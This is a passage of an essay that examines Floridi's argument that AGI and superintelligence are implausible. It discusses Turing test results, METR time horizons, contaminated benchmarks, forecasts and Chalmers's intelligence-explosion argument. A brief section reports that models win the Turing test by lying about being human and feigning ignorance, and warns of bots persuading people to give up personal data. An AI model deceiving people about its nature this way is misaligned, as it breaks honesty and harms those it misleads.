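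Recording the chip's activity worked no better. Some transistors switched on more often at particular levels of screen brightness, just as some neurons in the visual system respond to particular sights, but they had no direct role in setting the brightness. The average activity of whole regions had rhythms much like brain waves, but these were side effects of the chip's computation. A statistical test of which regions influence each other got some connections right and missed others. When Jonas and Kording reduced all the activity to six underlying patterns, they found the chip's clock and the signal for reading or writing memory, but not what the chip does with them.

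None of the methods recovered the explanation that electrical engineering students learn. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and sends numbers from small stores called registers to a unit that does arithmetic. That unit is made of adders, which are made of logic gates, each of which is made of a few transistors.

The methods failed on a chip far simpler than a brain, even though Jonas and Kording had perfect data about it. This suggests that more data alone will not explain the brain, and it supports Floridi's claim that people are a long way from understanding how brains work. But brains differ from chips, and the experiment might be unfair to neuroscience in some ways. Jonas and Kording tested only the start-up of three games, and they describe their use of the methods as naive. They also admit that disabling transistors would have revealed more if they had made the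 chip repeat one simple operation.

It also weakens the inference he draws from that claim. The wiring map did little to explain the chip, but the map and the behaviour of a single transistor were enough to make the simulated chip start *Donkey Kong*. Nobody needed to know what a register was. A neuron is much more complicated and less predictable than a transistor, so someone copying a brain would have to learn a lot about neurons and synapses, but would not have to know how billions of them produce intelligence.

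### Machines that came before their theory

Engineers have often built things that nobody could explain. Thomas Newcomen installed a steam engine to pump water out of a mine in 1712. The theory of how much work an engine can get from heat came over a century later, with Sadi Carnot in 1824 and the laws of thermodynamics around 1850. Carnot was trying to explain engines that already worked. Newcomen relied on some science, since his engine used air pressure, which people had demonstrated in the previous century, but he had no theory of heat.

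Plant breeders started with even less understanding. Thousands of years ago, farmers in Mexico turned teosinte, a wild grass with a few hard seeds on each ear, into maize by saving seed from the plants they liked best and sowing it again. Gregor Mendel did not publish the basic rules of heredity until 1866, and nobody knew the structure of DNA until 1953.

The atomic bomb, by contrast, depended on theory. Physicists discovered in 1938 that a uranium nucleus can split, and Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated in 1940 that a fairly small amount of one form, uranium-235, could sustain an explosive chain reaction. Uranium-235 makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium, and separating it took enormous factories. Nobody would have built them without a theory predicting the result.

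Tinkerers can improve something they don't understand if they can see partial success. A bad steam engine still pumps some water, so its owner can tell whether a change has improved it. A slightly better ear of maize feeds slightly more people. But a lump of uranium well below the critical mass does not explode at all, so a tinkerer who knew no physics would have no partial success to build on.

AGI, as most researchers define it, is a matter of how many tasks a machine can do and how well. A machine can do a tenth of them, or half, and testers can measure the difference. This makes AGI more like maize than the bomb, as long as there is some way to turn a measured failure into a better machine. But AGI may be more like the bomb if Deutsch is right that it depends on a single missing idea, because programs without the idea would get no closer to general intelligence, however many tasks they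 learned.

### Turing's child machine

In 1950, Alan Turing proposed a way to build an intelligent machine without understanding the brain. He guessed that a program able to hold a convincing conversation would need about a billion binary digits. At his own rate of about a thousand digits a day, sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish it if they discarded nothing. He therefore wanted a faster method.

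Turing suggested writing a program that simulates a child's mind instead of an adult's, and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and lots of blank pages, so that the starting program would be fairly easy to write. The experimenter would try one child machine, see how well it learned, and then try another. Turing compared this to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement replacing natural selection, which should make it faster. He also expected that the teacher would often have little idea of what was going on inside the pupil.

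He was probably too optimistic about the notebook, since evolution has already shaped a newborn's brain for learning. But developers of neural networks now do something similar. They write a fairly short program that defines the network and how to train it, and the network acquires its abilities through training. A tiny example shows how training can produce a procedure that nobody wrote.

Suppose that a program takes two numbers, x and y, and returns

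a × x + b × y.

The parameters a and b both start at 0, so at first the answer is always 0. The trainer has two examples. For 3 and 1 the right answer is 2, and for 1 and 3 it is −2. After each try, the error is the program's answer minus the right one, and gradient descent changes the parameters by

a → a − 0.1 × error × x,  b → b − 0.1 × error × y.

"Error × x" is the rate at which half the squared error changes as a changes, so the rule moves a in the direction that reduces the error. It does the same for b. The 0.1 sets the size of the step.

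| Numbers | Right answer | Program's answer | New a | New b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 1 and 3 | −2 | 1.2 | 0.28 | −0.76 |
| 3 and 1 | 2 | 0.08 | 0.856 | −0.568 |
| 1 and 3 | −2 | −0.848 | 0.741 | −0.914 |

After ten passes through the two examples, a is about 0.9999 and b is about −1. Given 10 and 4, a pair that was not in the examples, the program returns 5.999. It has learned to subtract, though the trainer never wrote an instruction to subtract. The same code would have learned to add if the examples had been sums.

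The trainer chose the form of the program, and with a different form the program might have learned something else or nothing. Roitblat emphasises this sort of human contribution. But the trainer could have made the same choice without knowing what rule the examples followed.

Anyone can read off what a program with two parameters has learned, but doing the same for larger networks takes serious research. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a small network that had learned to add numbers that wrap round after 113, as hours on a clock wrap round after 12. They found that it turned the numbers into angles and combined them using trigonometry. No programmer had suggested this method, and people understood it only after the network was already using it.

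Floridi himself describes how AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned to play board games better than any person by playing against itself, starting from only the rules. The people who built AlphaZero could not have written down how to play that well, because nobody knew. Floridi would reply that AlphaZero succeeds without any intelligence, and its ability is certainly narrow. But it does show that engineers can produce an ability they don't understand, and his argument holds only if they can't do the same for general ability.

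### What the brain did contribute

Neuroscience has still helped. In 1943 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts described a network of simplified neurons that either fire or don't. *Plural Embodiment(s) of Mind* recounts that McCulloch had earlier worked on mapping brain circuits, and that he came to see each neuron as a unit that performs logic on the signals it receives. A unit with two inputs computes "and" if it fires only when both are active, and "or" if one active input is enough.

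Engineers soon used this theory of the brain to build machines. Zanichelli and colleagues describe one that Marvin Minsky and Dean Edmonds made in 1951 out of vacuum tubes and motor-driven dials. It learned by adjusting its own connections. Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron followed in 1957. Later, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the visual cortex of cats that respond to edges in one small part of the scene. Their finding inspired the design of the networks that did well on ImageNet.

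Other important parts came from elsewhere. Backpropagation is an application of calculus, and in 1989 Francis Crick, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, argued that real brains were unlikely to learn that way. The transformer, the network design behind most language models, came from engineers working on translation. The at-a-glance summary describes modern AI designs as fundamentally different from brains, and compares them to glass crystals that sparkle like diamonds. This difference is a serious drawback for studying the brain, but AGI only has to do what people can do.

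So researchers took a few useful hints from the brain about parts and how to arrange them. In 1965, Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would require much more understanding of the brain than this. Neural networks became useful without that understanding, though this does not prove that they can become general without it.

### The tree and the moon

Sceptics can accept all of this and still deny that training leads to AGI. Floridi repeats a comparison that he tentatively credits to the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who criticised AI research from the 1960s onwards. Someone who climbs a tree gets closer to the moon but has not begun the journey there. At the top she can go no further, and what she has learned about climbing won't help her travel the rest of the way.

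Some AI research has made early progress with methods that later stalled. In 1954 researchers from Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a program that translated more than 60 Russian sentences into English, using 250 words and six rules of grammar. They predicted that machine translation might be a solved problem within three to five years. But most words have several meanings, and choosing between them often takes knowledge of the subject. Adding more words and rules made this problem worse. In 1966 an official review found that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, and most American funding ended.

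Floridi also argues that today's machines have zero intelligence, and that adding zeros always gives zero. This begs the question, because his premise is true only if intelligence means something like understanding, which machines might lack entirely. If intelligence means the ability to do tasks that people do, machines already have some and can gain more.

A rising score is not enough to answer Dreyfus, though, because someone climbing a tree also gains altitude. In 1926 Robert Goddard launched the first liquid-fuelled rocket, which reached a height of about 12 metres, lower than many trees. Unlike climbing a tree, it was a step towards the moon, because a rocket pushes against its own exhaust and needs no air or branches. Physicists already had an equation for how much speed a rocket gains from burning a given amount of fuel, so they could work out that a bigger rocket with several stages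 would reach the moon.

Nobody has an equation like that for intelligence, so the evidence has to come from how the method behaves as people extend it. One sign of a tree is that each new ability needs its own hand-built machinery. The translation program of 1954 would have needed new rules for every kind of sentence, and playing chess would have required a completely different program. A training method is more like a ladder if it keeps producing abilities that its developers didn't specifically aim for, as has happened with language models.

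Critics can also name a task in advance that they think the method will never manage, and then see whether more of the same training is enough. The test has to use new problems, because a model may have seen the old ones and their answers in its training data. If the same failures persist through many rounds of improvement while everything else gets better, they probably mark the limit of what the method can do.

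The best evidence that a method is like climbing a tree would be a demonstrated limit on what it can do, like the limit on the numbers that an n-gram model can add. Dreyfus's comparison doesn't identify such a limit for trained neural networks. It is a good warning against assuming that progress will continue, but it would apply equally well to Goddard's rocket, so we can't use it alone to tell which kind of progress we are seeing.

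Even good evidence that a training method improves steadily would not show that it can reach AGI, because it might first need more data or computing power than anyone could supply. That would be a reason to doubt that AGI is feasible by this method, but the doubt would not be based on ignorance of the brain.

### The cost of not understanding

Building something without understanding it has drawbacks. Exploding steam boilers killed thousands of people on American rivers in the nineteenth century, while engineers were still arguing about the cause. Dog breeders selected bulldogs for flat faces and unintentionally produced dogs that struggle to breathe, because the breathing problems came with the flat faces.

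Training can go wrong in the same way, because it selects for good results on the examples and accepts whatever else comes with them. Developers can inspect every parameter of a network and record every signal inside it, but the same complete access to their chip did not give Jonas and Kording an explanation of how it worked. They wrote in 2017 that there had been some progress in explaining networks that classify images, but that more complex networks remained completely opaque.

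If training leads to AGI, people may understand the machine as poorly as they now understand the brain, which would make it harder to predict and control. Floridi treats ignorance of how intelligence works as a reason not to worry, but that ignorance is reassuring only if it prevents anyone from building the machine.

The subtraction program shows the problem on a small scale. After its first step, with a at 0.6 and b at 0.2, it gives the right answer for 3 and 1. A trainer who tested it only on that example would think it had learned to subtract, but for 10 and 4 it would return 6.8 instead of 6. She could find the mistake by looking at the two parameters. In a network with hundreds of billions of parameters, developers might not find a similar mistake until the network was in use.

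## How the judgement of implausibility has fared since 2015

In 2013 Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google, said that many people in AI thought a computer might pass the Turing test within five years. Floridi, who called true AI implausible, expected machines to keep failing the test. In his 2015 essay, he promised to eat a plate of aubergine, which he hates, if a program won the gold medal of the Loebner Prize, a Turing test competition, before 16 July 2018. No program won it by that date.

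In 2022 Floridi wrote that no AI had ever passed the Turing test, which he called a "very low bar", and that programs kept failing in the same way, using tricks from the 1960s. He compared it to a driving test, which shows that people who fail are not safe drivers but doesn't guarantee that those who pass are. By this standard, the failures counted against machine intelligence, but a pass would not prove it.

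### The Turing test

Turing started from a party game in which an interrogator puts written questions to a man and a woman, and the man pretends to be a woman. He replaced the man with a machine and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often. People often say a machine passes if it fools 30% of interrogators for five minutes but, as *Who are you?* (2026) explains, those figures come from a separate prediction Turing made about machines around the year 2000. In 2014 the organisers of an event at the Royal Society announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed because it fooled a third of the judges. That reached the level Turing had predicted, but two-thirds of the judges could still tell that it was a machine.

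Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, reported a much better result. They used a three-party version of the test, in which an interrogator exchanges text messages with a person and a program at the same time and then decides which is the person. If interrogators can't tell the two apart, the program should be picked as the person half the time. In earlier tests of this kind, interrogators had spotted language models more than 90% of the time.

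The published account, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), reports that Jones and Bergen recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 online participants, who each played four rounds as the interrogator and four as the human witness. Games lasted up to five minutes, and the analysis covers 1,023 of them. Jones and Bergen tested GPT-4.5 and Llama 3.1 with two prompts. One contained little more than an instruction to convince the interrogator that the model was human. The other also gave the model the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. GPT-4o and ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, were included for comparison.

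| Program | Wins against students | Wins against online participants | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

With the persona, GPT-4.5 won 185 of its 254 games. Random guessing would have given it about 127 wins, and luck would rarely have changed that by more than 16. The interrogators therefore noticed some difference between GPT-4.5 and the person, but drew the wrong conclusion from it. Many relied on typos, slang or a gut feeling. Some correctly identified a witness as human because the witness didn't know something that any AI should know, so a program has to feign ignorance to do well.

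Jones and Bergen also ran a version in which every game lasted 15 minutes, with 205 new participants. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn, and also won at least half of its games.

This is weak evidence of general intelligence. In 61% of the shorter games the interrogators made small talk, and only 12% of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning. GPT-4.5's success also depended heavily on a persona written by people, and without it the model did not do significantly better than ELIZA. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the test increasingly measures how humanlike a program is, and that the models may be less able to work out for themselves what would make them seem human.

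Other versions of the test have given mixed results. In *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), a language model passed in Finnish, which has much less training text than English, but in a test among rock climbers the model knew the slang and could not talk convincingly about the physical side of climbing. Speech is harder. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), judges took the best system for a person in 38% of its English conversations, compared with 87% for real people. The Loebner gold medal required a program to handle sound and pictures as well as text, so Floridi's bet might have stayed safe for some years after 2018.

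Floridi was right that passing the test would not be enough. But he also described it as a way to check whether AI was getting any closer, and used the long run of failures as part of his case. The pass came three years after he wrote that there was no sign of a winner. If the failures were evidence that AI was getting nowhere, the pass must count as some evidence of progress.

### Proofs, long tasks and simple questions

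Floridi expected machines to outperform people at more and more tasks, and he never said that they would fail to prove theorems. But he explained their success by the amount of data they can process, and wrote that in such cases memory outperforms intelligence. That explanation fits badly with what has happened in mathematics.

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed a very precise limit on how irregular the prime numbers can be. Write π(x) for the number of primes up to x, and li(x) for a smooth estimate of that number, the integral of 1/ln t from 0 to x. One way to state the Riemann hypothesis is that

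|π(x) − li(x)| < √x ln x / 8π

for every x from 2,657 upwards (the π on the right is the ordinary 3.14159...). There are 78,498 primes up to a million, and the estimate is about 78,628. The difference is 130, well within the limit of about 550. Computers can check any number of cases like this, but a proof has to cover all of them, and for 167 years nobody found one.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved it. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Independent mathematicians ran it through several proof-checkers and announced the next day that every step was valid.

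According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided Claude's search, first in a simpler setting and then in one where he hoped to combine two ideas, and Claude supplied a crucial suggestion near the end. People still don't understand the proof. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

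A single proof, however famous, reveals little about everyday work. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, measures something closer to it, which it calls a time horizon. METR times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and then sees which of them a model can complete. Success usually falls as tasks get longer, roughly along a curve of the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

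where t is the time the task takes a skilled person and b sets how steeply success falls. The time horizon is h, the length at which the model succeeds half the time. With h at 27 hours and b at 1, for example, a model would complete 90% of three-hour tasks but only 25% of 81-hour ones.

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...* (November 2026), METR reported that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure was about an hour in March 2025. METR estimated that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

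A working year is about 2,000 hours, which is 6.2 doublings from 27, so at this rate models would reach it in under two years. But growth that looks exponential often levels off, and nobody knows where this curve will. Floridi illustrates the problem with a joke from The Economist, in which the average turkey's growth from 13.2 pounds in 1929 to over 30 pounds in 2014 implies that turkeys will dwarf the planet within 6,000 years. Even without extrapolation, a machine that can do half of the 27-hour tasks on METR's list is already a long way from the consolation prizes of 2015.

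The same models still make mistakes that few people would. *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), by Kelly and colleagues at Google, has 544 questions that people find easy, built from ones that some model had got wrong. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to be right every time, over repeated tries and slightly altered versions of a question, the average fell to 86%. Small error rates add up, so a model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, would get through five tries without a mistake only about 86% of the time. Nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers involved visual mistakes, such as misreading a picture, and extra reasoning helped much less with these than with text.

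Language models are also weak at controlling bodies. For *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave language models control of a simulated humanoid and set them ten tasks. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. This weakness matters a lot for a definition of AGI that includes physical work such as plumbing, but very little for Morris and colleagues' definition, which excludes it. The unreliability matters for both, because someone who hires an accountant expects her to read the same invoice correctly every time.

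### Contaminated benchmarks

In October 2026 Landgrebe and Smith argued that rising scores are poor evidence of general ability, because the tests are compromised. Their main example is SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix real bugs from public software projects. By early 2026 the top systems scored near 80% on its human-checked version. That February, OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting the results. Models from several developers could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory, presumably because the projects were in their training data.

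OpenAI had also audited 138 problems that a strong model kept failing, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Landgrebe and Smith count this against the scores too, but some of these flaws make the scores too low, because the tests reject correct solutions. The audit is a good reason to distrust the benchmark, but it doesn't show that the benchmark always overstates the models' ability.

When SWE-bench Pro, a newer test, was released, leading models scored about 23% on it, while comparable models scored above 70% on the old test. SWE-bench Pro includes private code that the models are unlikely to have seen. But its tasks are also longer and harder, as Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge, so these figures don't show how much of the drop comes from the loss of familiar answers.

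Landgrebe and Smith cite similar evidence about other tests. Some commercial models could guess a wrong option that researchers had hidden from a multiple-choice question, which is hard to explain unless the models had seen the question before. Models that grade other models tend to prefer long answers. On Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote for the better of two anonymous answers, some companies privately tried many versions of a model and published only the best score. Landgrebe and Smith connect these problems to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it.

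Their criticism works well against high scores on old public tests, and against any definition of AGI that such scores could satisfy. It doesn't apply to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. No one had a proof, so the training data contained none to memorise, and sounding confident or writing at length doesn't help an answer pass a proof-checker. The same is true of the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, which OpenAI solved in September 2026. A model is less likely to have seen METR's new tasks than an old public test, and conversations in a Turing test are different every time.

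Landgrebe and Smith accept that a broken test does not show that an ability is missing, but they predict that tests with constantly renewed material will show that machines cannot cope with text sequences absent from their training. This prediction has already gone badly. Williams thinks that the Riemann proof, at 17 million lines, is probably longer than all the Lean code people have ever written. Most of its sequences cannot have been in the training data. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that the proof recombines familiar steps, but proofs by human mathematicians do this too.

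Their better reply is that mathematics is what they call a logic system, with explicit rules, and that they expect machines to fail in the open, changing world instead. Proofs are also unusually well suited to machines, because a model can try thousands of ideas and the checker throws out the bad ones. The public hears about the success but not about how many other problems the same model failed to solve, so a famous proof is somewhat like the best score out of many private attempts. It shows that the model can sometimes do something extraordinary, but not how often it can do ordinary things. Results like METR's and Kelly and colleagues' are needed for that, and in them machines cope with a great deal of new material but not reliably enough.

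### Agency without intelligence

Floridi answered this kind of progress before most of it happened, writing in 2015 that our devices outperform us in ever more tasks "despite being no cleverer than a toaster". By 2022 he described this as a divorce between agency and intelligence. An agent in his sense acts on its surroundings, learns from the results and can change its own rules. Until recently, anything that did all this successfully needed at least the intelligence of a dog. Floridi thinks engineers have now built successful agents that have no intelligence.

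Floridi restated the view in an interview that Public Seminar published in June 2025. Asked whether Searle's criticism still stood after the advances in neural networks, he answered "Absolutely". He described a million-piece jigsaw of Raphael's *The School of Athens* on a transparent screen, with a person on one side and an AI on the other. The person sees sky, buildings and books and uses them to place the pieces, while the AI sees only the white backs and matches their shapes by enormous numbers of calculations. Anyone watching the picture appear, he said, would be convinced that the AI understood it. He also compared AI to a dishwasher, since a visitor who finds clean plates can't infer how they were washed, or whether Floridi or the machine did it.

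Floridi may be right about understanding, but the AI in his example completes the puzzle. If machines can complete every puzzle that people can, they have general intelligence by any of the performance definitions. Floridi more or less anticipated this objection when he wrote in 2022 that if someone defines thinking as doing things better by processing more data, "then we are having a linguistic debate". That is true, but his own argument also depends on a definition, because a lack of understanding counts only against strong AI.

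Floridi could defend the claim by arguing that some tasks need the picture. If a piece of the jigsaw is missing, the person can paint a new one, but the AI sees only white, so it can just cut out the right shape. If there are real tasks like this, machines should keep failing at them, and Floridi could name some in advance. Instead he insists that we can learn nothing about the process from the result. If so, no machine's achievement could count against his claim. He criticizes the Singularitarians for the same thing when he calls their faith irrefutable.

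His account does suggest where machines might stop. He says that they succeed largely because people have "enveloped" the world, adapting it to what the machines can handle. A dishwasher works because engineers built a watertight box around spinning jets and because somebody loads it, but it couldn't wash dishes at a sink. The results of late 2026 fit this idea quite well. Lean is an almost perfect envelope, since every statement in it has an exact form and a computer can check every step. A kitchen isn't enveloped in this way, and the simulated humanoid shows how much harder things get when a model has to control a body.

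But the envelope is already very large. Lawyers, accountants, programmers and administrators do most of their work on computers, in documents and messages that a language model can read and write. A machine that never left this environment could match the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks. And people keep enlarging the envelope, as Floridi himself warns, because it is profitable. The envelope argument therefore gives a reason to expect robots to lag behind, but hardly any reason to think AGI is implausible.

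Understanding matters even less to whether a system is dangerous. Smallpox, which understands nothing, killed roughly 300 million people in the twentieth century. A chess program can capture a queen without any idea what a queen is. Jones describes the Turing test as "a game about lying for the models", and says that they seem to be really good at it. Bergen worries that people will use bots to get others to hand over their social security numbers. Someone persuaded by a message to empty her savings account loses the same amount whether or not the program that wrote it understood what savings are.

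A lack of understanding could make a machine less dangerous if it caused the machine to break down whenever a plan met an unexpected obstacle, but testers would see those failures and could measure them. It could also make a machine more dangerous if the machine behaved sensibly in familiar situations but bizarrely in new ones. In both cases, the relevant evidence is what the machine does.

Floridi partly agrees. He thinks the serious risk is people misusing these technologies, so he accepts that machines without intelligence can help to do enormous harm. He denies only that they would do it of their own accord. That is a separate claim about what machines will aim at and how much freedom people will give them. The difference between syntax and semantics does not settle it, because a program can pursue a target persistently without understanding what the target means.

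### Whether AGI has already arrived

Some academics think the argument over plausibility is out of date because AGI already exists. Four academics at the University of California San Diego wrote the *Nature* comment of February 2026: the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, the machine learning researcher Mikhail Belkin, the linguist and computer scientist Leon Bergen, and David Danks, who works on data science, philosophy and policy. According to Johnson, who described the comment for the university, they discussed the question for about a year, during which Jones and Benjamin Bergen, at the same university, published their Turing test result.

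LeCun and three co-authors replied the same month in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They object that skill with language is not enough. They cite Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's coffee test, in which a machine must enter an unfamiliar kitchen and make a cup of coffee. People manage this easily because they adapt well to unfamiliar places.

LeCun and his co-authors also think the whole debate rests on the illusion that human intelligence is general. Magnus Carlsen is probably the best human chess player ever, yet an ordinary computer program beats him easily. They conclude that he is good at chess only by the standards of a species that is bad at it, and that people think their intelligence is general because they can't see what it lacks. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk answered that this confuses general intelligence with universal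 intelligence, and that a brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. The reply is that nobody has enough of these, and that a person with a finite life and memory can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

Against Chen and colleagues, this is only an objection to their use of the word "general". The coffee test is a stronger objection because nearly every adult can pass it.

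*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) helps to show why the two sides talk past each other. Its author, Angshul Majumdar, argues that "this system is an AGI" has no definite meaning until someone specifies which tasks count, how often each comes up, how to measure success, and what resources the system may use. He defines a system's generality as its average performance over those tasks,

G = E[Π(τ, A; B)],

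where Π is how well system A does on a task τ with resources B, and the average depends on how often each task comes up.

An imaginary system that succeeds at 95% of desk tasks and 60% of physical ones averages 91.5% if nine tasks in ten are desk tasks, but 77.5% if half are. Someone who sets the threshold for AGI at 90% would say it has arrived in the first case but not the second, although the system is the same. An average also doesn't show how reliable a system is on each task. Two systems can both average 95% when one fails occasionally at everything and the other always fails at 5% of the tasks.

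Part of the dispute is therefore verbal, and the *Nature* comment does not prove that Floridi was wrong. If the definition requires reliable learning on the job, the memory weakness that Hendrycks and colleagues found in GPT-5 would have ruled it out. If it requires handling a kitchen, the humanoid results count against even the latest models. The two sides now disagree about how much of the human range machines cover and which gaps matter. In 2015 they would have had little in that range to argue about beyond board games and the like. Nordmann's definition of plausibility depends partly on surprise, and it would be strange to be very surprised if the remaining gaps closed.

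### What forecasters expect

Surveys suggest that even before Floridi wrote, only a minority of researchers thought artificial general intelligence would never arrive. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked about 550 people in 2012 and 2013 when a machine would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, and 170 answered. The median answers were 2022 for a 10% chance, 2040 for a 50% chance and 2075 for a 90% chance. Only 4% said the chance would never reach 50%, and 16.5% said it would never reach 90%.

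The sample was not neutral, because it included people who had attended AGI conferences that Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted, and these people were much more likely to reply than members of a Greek professional association. But the most-cited AI researchers, surveyed as a separate group, gave an even chance by 2050, only a decade later. Opinion may also have shifted before then. At a 2006 conference marking fifty years of AI research, 41% of respondents thought that machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence. The two questions differ, so the fall is only suggestive.

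Forecasts of this kind depend heavily on wording. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers when machines would outperform people at every possible task, and their combined answer was an even chance by 2047. The year before, the date had been 2060. When the 2023 survey asked instead when machines would be able to take over every occupation, which ought to happen at about the same time, the date was 2116. With a 69-year gap between answers to such similar questions, the researchers can't have a very precise idea of the date.

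Researchers have sometimes been too cautious. In a survey of 21 participants at a 2009 conference on AGI, the estimated date for an even chance of passing the Turing test was 2040. Even these enthusiasts gave a date 15 years after GPT-4.5 passed. But Schmidt's "many people in AI" were seven years too early. Floridi was right about 2018, and the people who expected a machine to pass eventually were also right.

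The leaders of AI companies expect AGI much sooner than survey respondents do. In *'It's Soon'* (October 2026), The Free Press Journal reported that Hassabis expected it within two to three years and was "updating nearer and nearer". He sets a high standard for AGI: a machine with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has suggested testing whether a system that knew only what people knew in 1911 could devise general relativity. Shane Legg, who founded DeepMind with him, uses a lower standard, "Minimal AGI", for a system that can do the cognitive tasks that people typically can. Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026) that Legg put the chance of reaching it by then at over one half, with 65% as a provisional figure.

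Both men have a great deal to gain from such forecasts, which attract investors, staff and government attention. Floridi warned in 2015 that the last people to ask whether something is possible are those with "abundant financial reasons to reassure you that it is". His warning is a good reason to give Hassabis's date less weight. But both men also see unreleased models, and Legg's view predates the boom. In 2011, when DeepMind was a small start-up, he gave even odds of human-level AI by 2028.

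The case against "utterly implausible" doesn't depend on either man. The academics in the 2012–13 survey had less money at stake, and most of them thought it more likely than not that machines would be able to do most human jobs this century. Their agreement doesn't prove them right, and their predicted dates aren't very reliable. But Floridi claimed that nothing in current or foreseeable computer science makes such machines even remotely plausible. Since he last wrote that, in 2022, computer scientists have built systems that pass for people in conversation and complete skilled work that would take a person days.

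## The further step from general intelligence to superintelligence

AGI only has to match people, but a superintelligence has to far exceed the best of them. So someone could expect AGI within a few years and still find superintelligence implausible, because the methods that lead to AGI might stop working before they get that far.

Suppose researchers use whole brain emulation to copy a competent accountant's brain onto a computer, and the copy can do everything she can. Chalmers notes that, beyond a certain point, making an emulation more accurate does not make it more intelligent. A more exact copy would only be more like the accountant. The copy might finish a year's accounts in an afternoon on a faster computer, and her firm could run a thousand copies, but neither would make any copy a great mathematician. Researchers would have to change the emulation itself to do that, and they would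 need to know what to change.

### From Good's machine to Chalmers's premises

Good argued in 1965 that progress would not stop at the first very intelligent machine. With one unstated step filled in, his argument runs:

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every person in all intellectual activities.
2. Designing machines is one of these activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than people can.
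4. If people designed the first one, it can therefore design a machine better than itself, and its successors can do the same.
5. So there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good's ultraintelligent machine is already a superintelligence, so his argument doesn't explain how AGI would lead to one. Step 4 also shows only that each machine can design a better one, not how much better it would be. An endless series of improvements can add up to very little if each is much smaller than the last.

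Chalmers's version deals with both problems. He distinguishes human-level "AI" from "AI+", which is more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++", which is as far beyond that person as she is beyond a mouse. He argues that there will be AI, that it will lead to AI+ within decades, and that AI+ will lead to AI++ within decades after that, unless something such as a war or a ban prevents it.

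David Chalmers supports the step from human-level AI to AI+, meaning AI more intelligent than humans, by claiming that people will probably build AI by an "extendible" method, one that they can easily improve. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, since getting better at reproducing doesn't produce more intelligent children. Machine learning probably is extendible, because developers can improve the learning procedure or run it for longer. Chalmers's claim is therefore plausible for trained networks, though it would fail if human-level ability happened to be the most that training could produce.

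The step to AI++ depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis: whenever a system becomes more intelligent, it gets better at designing intelligent systems by a proportionate amount. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the one before, the 49th is more than 100 times as intelligent as the original. But suppose that a 10% gain leads to a gain of only 5% in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. The total after infinitely many generations is

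1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × 1.0125 × ... ≈ 1.21,

so no machine in the series is ever more than about 21% better than the original.

Chalmers accepts that the thesis could fail in this way. It could also fail because intelligence has an upper limit, or because more intelligent systems are not always better designers. He adds that the argument does not need a single quantity called intelligence. It could start with programming ability, if better programmers can write even better programmers. But an explosion in programming ability would matter to medicine or diplomacy only as far as medical or diplomatic ability improved with it, which is a separate question.

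### Turkeys and the shape of growth

Floridi objects that people who expect superintelligence extend growth curves too far. His example is The Economist's joke that turkeys will one day dwarf the planet. The magazine also calculated that they would be as big as people in 150 years. The arithmetic is correct. If turkeys kept growing at their 1929 to 2014 rate, they would weigh about 128 pounds by then, and after 6,000 years each would have roughly thirty times the mass of the Earth.

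Floridi notes that growth often follows an S-shaped curve instead, starting out almost exponential and then levelling off. The simplest such curve is the logistic, which Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, also uses to show how explosive growth might end. If A is the quantity that grows, K is its ceiling and k sets the speed, then

dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K).

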